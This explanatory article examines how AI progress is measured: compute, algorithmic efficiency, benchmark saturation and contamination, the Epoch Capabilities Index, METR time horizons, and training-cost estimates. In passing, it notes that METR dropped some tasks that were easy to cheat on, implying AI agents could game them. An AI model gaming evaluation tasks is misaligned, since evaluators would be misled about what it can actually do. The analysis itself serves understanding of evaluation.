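The study's title uses "secret sauce" to mean a developer's lasting advantage over others that use the same compute. Differences between companies account for about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues express each company's advantage as a multiple of compute, relative to small developers. Microsoft's models scored as if Microsoft had used about 60 times more compute than it did, and DeepSeek's as if it had used 2.3 times more. DeepSeek's low figure may partly reflect the overcounting of its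 mixture-of-experts models.

The estimates for the companies with the largest runs are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Those for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all less than 1.2 standard errors from zero. The evidence for secret sauce is strongest among smaller models, where a developer can experiment repeatedly.

Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Among models from the major developers, after allowing for compute, company and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects deliberate specialisation, since it rises to 186 times on a difficult mathematics test. A prediction of a model's score from its FLOP count, developer and year can therefore be wrong by the equivalent of more than a tenfold difference in compute.

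### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Chinchilla's recipe is an example of an improvement. By the corrected formula, a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion tokens would match Gopher's loss with half the compute. The saving comes from how the developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens, and doesn't require better chips or text.

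Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training an image-recognition network to the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency had doubled roughly every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, or halving every seven or eight months.

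Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate using benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate methods from compute, they needed to know how much compute alone adds. They looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, and had enough data for three, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability at a fixed level of compute was rising by 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth a multiplication of compute by

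e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Estimates of how fast methods improve are very uncertain. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, while the full range runs from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a model is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods have become ten times more efficient since 2020, its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

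If raw compute grows fivefold a year, the efficiency estimates lead to very different totals. The last column gives compute's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth over three years | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1 time) | 5 times | 125 times | 100% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3,375 times | 59% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 27,000 times | 47% |
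| 50 times | 250 times | about 16 million times | 29% |

A chart of raw FLOP would show 125-fold growth over three years regardless of how fast efficiency improved. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the chart understates growth in effective compute by a factor of 27, and if it improves sixfold, by a factor of 216. Two models released three years apart with the same FLOP count would differ in effective compute by the same factors.

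As the table shows, Epoch AI's two-thirds share for compute requires efficiency to improve by a factor of a little over 2 a year when compute grows by a factor of 5. The newer study points to a smaller share for compute, since frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and better methods alone accounted for about 0.30. The two estimates cover different periods and measure performance differently, and the newer one includes the arrival of reasoning models.

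### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Compute and methods have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. If every model of 2024 used both more compute and better techniques than every model of 2022, you couldn't tell from the scores alone which had helped. Ho and colleagues used the Llama families for this reason, but each contains only four models. If compute matters slightly less than the families suggest, methods must account for more of the rise in capability, and the exponential in the formula magnifies the difference. That is why the Llama 3.1 family, in which capability rose by only 0.12 units instead of 0.18 or 0.20, gives such a high rate.

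The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. A technique might cut the compute needed tenfold at 10²⁵ FLOP and very little at 10²¹, but there wasn't enough data to check.

Mertens and colleagues get unstable estimates of how much shared methods improved the effectiveness of compute. Across all 809 models, those methods made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first period and the last, or about 3.5 times a year. Nearly all of that gain came before the second period, and none came after it. Among the 122 models from major developers, the paper's coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

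Some apparent gains in efficiency come from compute used to train another model. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score had fallen fiftyfold among major developers, ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Training on those tokens accounts for almost the whole figure, so it seems to leave out the much greater compute used to train the original. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained to imitate others from their estimate.

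Researchers also find better methods by running experiments. The usual count of training compute leaves out the FLOP these experiments use, so part of the progress credited to methods also depended on compute.

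## Why forecasters distrusted benchmarks as long-run measures

A benchmark score reflects compute, data and methods together, so a forecaster who trusted scores wouldn't need to separate their effects. A good test can show which of this year's models writes better code, but it rarely allows a comparison between this year's best model and one from five years ago, and measuring a long-run trend requires that comparison.

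### Tests wear out

A test separates models only while they get some of it right and some of it wrong. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. They add that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before scores bunch up near the top, which researchers call saturation.

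MMLU, the exam on which Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in 2022, has saturated, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. The best model at the new exam's release scored 13.4 percent, and about a year later Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 44.7 percent.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was saturated within fourteen months. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Later that year, Ho and colleagues still thought the hardest benchmarks were well beyond any current model, though they warned that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of new tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported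 that month that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 didn't exist in 2024, so forecasters couldn't have used it then, and it can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

Training compute has no maximum value, so its record since 1952 uses a single scale. A comparable record of test scores would require joining dozens of short series, each on its own scale.

### Points on different tests don't match

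A ten-point gain from 80 to 90 percent halves a model's errors, while one from 20 to 30 percent removes only an eighth of them. How much improvement a point represents also depends on how the test's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, describes a tradeoff in test design. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small improvement in a model moves the score a lot, but only within a narrow band of ability. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the test covers a wider band but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisy.

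Tier 4 scores rose by more than 90 points in fourteen months, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 31 in about a year. The two tests have different questions and a different spread of difficulty, so these gains don't show that AI improved about three times as much at mathematics as at general academic knowledge.

Narrow tests also make steady progress look sudden. When a test's problems are similar, a small improvement takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving most. Scores on Tier 4 rose from near zero in July 2025 to near perfect by September 2026. Over almost the same period, Epoch AI's broader index of capability rose at about its usual pace.

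### Leaked answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in public software projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automatic checks. When researchers released the benchmark in October 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. The well-known rise in scores from 2 percent in 2023 therefore combines results from two different tests.

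OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing the 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed. By then, models were usually solving the rest. In at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly might still have scored only about 84 percent.

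The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is hard to prevent when the projects and their fixes are public. When a check rejects correct solutions, a model that passes it may be remembering the accepted one, so the two defects make each other worse. Near the top of the scale, a rise of two points could mean better programming or better recall.

Keeping problems private, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath, makes leaks less likely but doesn't prevent faulty questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, while the 5 percent score from July 2025 was on the original.

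Developers can also train towards a test without ever seeing its questions. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained in a post on the measure's limitations that any task a program can mark automatically can also be used for reinforcement learning (METR, 2026). A test designer who wants scores to reflect real ability must therefore make tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies already train on.

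Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, add that designers often choose questions because current models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that the best models could answer. Such a test makes models look worse relative to people than a fair sample of questions would. Stanford's *AI Measurement Science* project traces problems like these to how researchers build benchmarks, often without formal standards of validity, reliability or calibration.

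### What a count of operations leaves out

Training compute avoids these defects because it doesn't measure performance. A FLOP count can't saturate, leak or contain a faulty question, but it also doesn't measure how well a model works. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same training compute, so people had to test them to find out which was better.

A forecaster watching only training compute would have missed a recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark results. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration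 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it stressed how uncertain that figure was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

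Still, whether AI is improving faster is a question about outputs. Researchers have tried to fix benchmarks by combining many of them and by measuring the difficulty of tasks in terms of the time people need to complete them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on item response theory, which examiners use to separate a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that in the simplest form, each person has one number for ability and each question has one for difficulty. Together, these give the probability of a correct answer.

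Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which is high when the questions are about equally hard. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the score is 50 percent.

The formula can compare models that took different tests, provided that the tests overlap. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that two models have these scores:

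| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 50% | Not taken |
| Newer model | Not taken | 73% | 27% |

The older model scored 50 percent on the middle test, so its capability level equals that test's difficulty. It scored 88 percent on the easy test, so that test is 2 units lower. The newer model scored 73 percent on the middle test, so it is 1 unit above the older model. It scored 27 percent on the hard test, so that test is 1 unit above the newer model. By the same formula, the newer model would score about 95 percent on the easy test, and the older model would score about 12 percent on the hard test.

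The real calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit determines only relative positions, so they had to choose a zero point and a unit. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly without being retested.

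In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 had about thirteen months earlier, a gain of roughly 15 points a year. Ho and colleagues had found an earlier trend of 0.55 of their original units a year, which converts to 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the scale. The frontier was therefore advancing at about its old rate while Tier 4 scores rose from 5 percent to nearly 100.

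One number can't describe everything a model does. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Still, the single number predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues, at METR, measured a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the harder ones, which takes about eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. The people they timed had about five years of relevant experience on average. The researchers then gave the tasks to AI agents, which are models equipped with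 tools for running code, and fitted a curve for each agent:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, the curve predicts 20 percent success on five-hour tasks.

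The hour in a one-hour time horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much sooner. The agent's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

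Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days with an interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR extended the test to 228 tasks and published revised estimates, METR (2026), including these:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
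| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so later versions of these figures differ somewhat. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other times were estimates. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate of where its success rate falls to half depends on a handful of long ones.

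### What the new measures fix

Both measures let researchers compare models that no single test could separate. The index can continue as long as designers write harder tests and enough models take both the old and the new ones. Time horizons use a unit that people understand, and researchers can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. But both measures need a steady supply of new tests, and METR's takes a great deal of skilled labour. For its first version, Kwa and colleagues recorded more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

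METR has had to extend its scale again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its new assessment of public models, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found models weaker where the work calls for judgement. For example, METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

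Changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR moved from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth over a year from about 10 times to about 17 times. The long-run doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the trend's slope is more reliable than any one model's value.

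Minutes of human work aren't a perfectly even unit either. Fithian re-estimated the horizons in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

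Fithian's finding might explain part of the apparent acceleration of 2024. Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4o, released that May with a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached about an hour by the following February. The finding can't be the whole explanation, because horizons grew from 60 to 320 minutes between February and November 2025, with a doubling time of less than four months, at a stage where the conversion is close to even.

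Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain on its index to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this is an assumption that rests on the formula, and no one can check it against an outside measure. The points have some meaning through their link to time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The new measures reduce the effect of faulty questions but do not eliminate it. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 in its January revision, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. Combining many benchmarks makes any one faulty question matter less, but if most benchmarks contain errors, the index will too. Ho and colleagues also use average scores, since results for single questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two equal halves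 would roughly double its weight in the index without changing the questions.

Training to the test remains the most serious defect. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that models reached in 2025. The topics of those tasks were also public, so a company could train on similar tasks without intending to raise its score. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, the index would show their models closer to the leading ones than they are.

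Even an honest score on a well-made test may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 percent in October. That spring, METR's benchmark had put one model's 50 percent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more, so the gap is at least about fourfold. Naam estimates a much larger gap at 80 percent success, with the horizons implied by the Epoch index 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

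Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it, and that AI agents' results matched the contractors' times better. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could well take METR's hired testers a working day or more. Naam's ratios are larger than 18, though, so familiarity with the code probably doesn't explain the whole gap. His comparison also extrapolates the link between index points and time horizons past the longest tasks METR could measure reliably.

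### The charts people draw now

METR's chart now fills much of the role that OpenAI's chart of training runs had in 2018. Timeline models use it, and companies now publish similar measures. OpenAI reports success by length of task, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Anthropic tracks progress with an internal capability index. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, most of the official graphs plotted benchmark scores against price, as the blogger thezvi shows in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

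Companies' secrecy about training has helped output measures to spread, because outsiders can test a public model without knowing how its developer trained it.

Compute still features prominently in charts of the industry's resources. Three of the ten short analyses that Epoch AI published between 16 September and 18 November 2026 measured the supply of computing power, and one of these found that new global capacity was doubling every nine months. Two others used the Capabilities Index to compare models. None of the ten plotted the training compute of individual models, though Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still does.

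## Why forecasters counted operations and not dollars

Forecasters who wanted to track inputs could have tracked money, which is how economists usually measure investment in an industry. Readers also understand a budget without learning what a FLOP is. A simple identity connects the two measures:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Training compute is a developer's spending multiplied by hardware price-performance, the number of operations each dollar buys. The growth factors of the two terms therefore multiply as well. If a developer's spending doubles in a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, training compute triples.

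### Multiplying the growth rates

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of training a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They assumed that price-performance improved by a factor of 1.38 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude). Together these rates imply that compute grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, but Epoch AI measured 4 to 5.

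| Data | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | Product | Measured growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, 41 models | 2.4 times | 1.38 times | 3.3 times | 4–5 times |
| Cottier and colleagues, without Google's chips | 3.0 times | 1.38 times | 4.1 times | 4–5 times |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5 times | 1.49 times | 5.2 times | 5 times |

Precision probably accounts for part of the gap. The 1.38 figure is for calculations with 32-bit numbers, and developers have since switched to shorter ones. Cottier and colleagues didn't estimate how many more operations a dollar buys as a result. In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Musser (2022) found that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, performed only 5 percent more 32-bit operations per rental dollar than its 2017 predecessor.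 With shorter numbers, Nvidia's newest chips trained models two to three times faster than its 2017 chips.

Google's chips may account for more of the gap. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and for years didn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. When they left out models trained on TPUs, spending grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, which nearly closes the gap. But the comparison is inexact because the measured growth in compute still includes those models. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier. Epoch AI found that utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but had data for only 22 models.

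Epoch AI's latest growth rates for training spending and chip price-performance multiply to almost exactly the measured growth in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 while the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and covers all AI chips sold, including those never used to train a frontier model.

### How Cottier and colleagues priced a training run

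"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" started with 276 models published between October 2015 and December 2023 and kept the 41 that met Epoch AI's top-ten definition of a frontier model. It then priced their training runs in three ways.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value its hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They took the purchase price of the chips, added the cost of servers and networking, and assumed that the equipment loses about 28 percent of its value in a year as better chips appear. By this formula, a three-month run on a new cluster costs about 8 percent of the cluster's price, before electricity. The most expensive runs were GPT-4's, at $40 million, and Gemini Ultra's, at $30 million. On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of the cost, the rest of the servers 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

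The simpler method multiplies the hours the chips ran by what a cloud company would have charged per hour to rent them. It gives a similar growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but cost estimates about twice as high. Cottier and colleagues think it overstates the cost for developers that own their chips or have negotiated private rates. Either method would therefore do for estimating growth, but the choice of method alone could change the dollar figure for a single model by a factor of two.

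The third method estimates the full cost of developing a model, including experiments and staff. It took so much work that it was applied to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent. Without company shares, which are a large part of researchers' pay, the staff portion falls to between 19 and 33 percent.

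AI companies don't publish what they pay, so estimates of staff costs involve a lot of guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed on each model's paper, assumed that most had spent between 5 and 80 percent of their time on the model, and used pay data from websites to value a year's work at between $210,000 and $690,000. Google listed 941 contributors to Gemini and OpenAI listed 284 to GPT-4. A company that credits people more generously therefore appears to have spent more.

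### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI also broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data for each factor cover different models.

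Spending went mainly to more chips and longer runs, which together increased chip-hours about 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold growth in cost. So an hour on a current chip cost developers about the same from one year to the next, while the chip did about 1.4 times as much work in that hour.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts now is tied to today's chips and methods, while one who waits gets better ones. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times, so a day of training is worth about 4 times as much after a year's wait. If a run lasts L years and must finish by a fixed date, its value is proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is highest at L = 1 / ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months. Run lengths have recently grown by 1.4 times a year and would reach that limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August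 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will have to buy more chips or better ones to keep compute growing at the same pace.

### One run, several prices

"What did GPT-4 cost?" has at least three answers, all from Cottier and colleagues.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value lost by the hardware during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Value lost by the hardware during the whole of development | $90 million |
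| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The final run's estimated compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP whichever of the three kinds of cost a forecaster uses. A series that mixed the three could show a false twentyfold jump, and news reports often don't make clear which kind they are reporting.

The cost of AlphaGo Zero also depends on how it is counted. Carey noted that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had put the cost of its hardware at up to $35 million, and that the final run would also have cost about $35 million at Google's public rental price. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that price, which gives about $3 million. For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations, Lohn and Musser calculated $1.65 million by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed, though they thought $4.6 million more accurate. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a post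 on LessWrong, gives $5 million to $12 million for the same number of operations.

The price of an operation also depends on who is buying. Gemini Ultra took about 2.5 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, but its estimated cost is lower because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its chips. According to Epoch AI, in early 2025 Google got 18 times as much computing performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e as customers got from the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. Epoch AI's estimates imply that even in 2016 and 2017, a dollar bought over four times as many operations for the image model PolyNet as for the language model MoE-Multi, published two months later.

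Prices also change unevenly. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A chart of spending would have tracked compute closely until mid-2024, but after that it would have understated the growth in compute by a factor of about two each year.

Most dollar estimates also start from a count of operations, so they contain its errors and add new ones. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts compute into dollars by dividing the FLOP count by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. It assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of rated speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those ranges, a run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP could cost between $12 million and $56 million.

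Because developers now disclose so little, forecasters sometimes estimate a model's training cost before its operation count. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI knew more about the cluster's size and the run's length than about the FLOP, so it calculated the cost directly. The dollar figure also came first for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published in December 2024. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, training the model to handle longer passages took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

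2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also left out staff costs and was not the amount DeepSeek had paid for its chips.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and many people took $5.6 million to be the price of catching up with the leading American companies. That figure predates R1, so it doesn't include R1's reasoning training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that the sum was a fiftieth of what comparable models had cost. That would put their cost at about $280 million, seven times the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run.

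Counting operations makes it easier to see that most of DeepSeek's saving came from using a sixth as many operations as GPT-4. DeepSeek's pretraining run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. GPT-4's run comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ per dollar at the $40 million estimate, and about half that at typical cloud prices. DeepSeek's operations were therefore at most a couple of times cheaper than OpenAI's had been two years earlier, about what better chips would explain.

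Other developers have objected to quoting a single sum. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives elapsed time instead. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developers pointed out that even this covers only applying a recipe they already had. For post-training, they had to run several experiments to find good settings for each model, and one stage that needed about 18 hours of computing took days because the cluster was unstable.

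### Where the rest of the money goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that, since the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the cluster size, length and price of its training run gives about $400 million. The other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

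The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the end of the year. OpenAI also spread some of its research costs over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed that meant two. But the final runs would still be a small share of the total even if it were off by a third.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research compute budget and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, against 9.6 percent of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

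If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, it would have spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute for every $5.6 million spent on a final run. The ratios describe whole companies over about a year, so this is only a rough guide to what one model cost. A company that follows others can also skip experiments the leaders have already done, though Denain and Wu found only weak evidence for this.

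The new shares also cast doubt on the older cost estimates. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but company budgets suggest 4 to 10 times. Budgets include research towards future models, which explains some of the difference, but the $90 million estimate for GPT-4's development may well be too low. The new shares measure spending, however, and final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending because experiments leave chips idle more often.

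### The case for dollars

The conventional FLOP count leaves out most experiments, while a company's budget includes them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that most of the cost of AI is now in experiments. A forecaster who believes that experiments produce better methods should want to know how fast spending on them is growing. A budget also includes staff and data, which have no FLOP count, though published cost estimates often omit them. Even Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data.

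Dollars also show how much a company is giving up. At the current rate of improvement in chips, a developer could use ten times as much compute for the same money after about six years. A developer that makes the same increase in a single year has to spend much more, though the FLOP count would be the same in both cases.

Finally, money limits how far compute can grow. Once spending on the largest run rises no faster than the economy, further growth in compute depends mostly on cheaper operations. If the economy grows 3 percent a year and price-performance improves 1.38 times a year, compute doubles about every two years. Epoch AI has described this as an eventual slowdown to below the trend before deep learning. Spending can also rise for political reasons. Epoch AI estimated that a US national project on the relative scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could pay for a training run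 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

### When the 3.4-month trend would become unaffordable

Forecasters used this kind of limit to judge how long the trend in OpenAI's 2018 post could last. In July 2018, Carey assumed that compute would grow tenfold a year and that its price would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including experiments.

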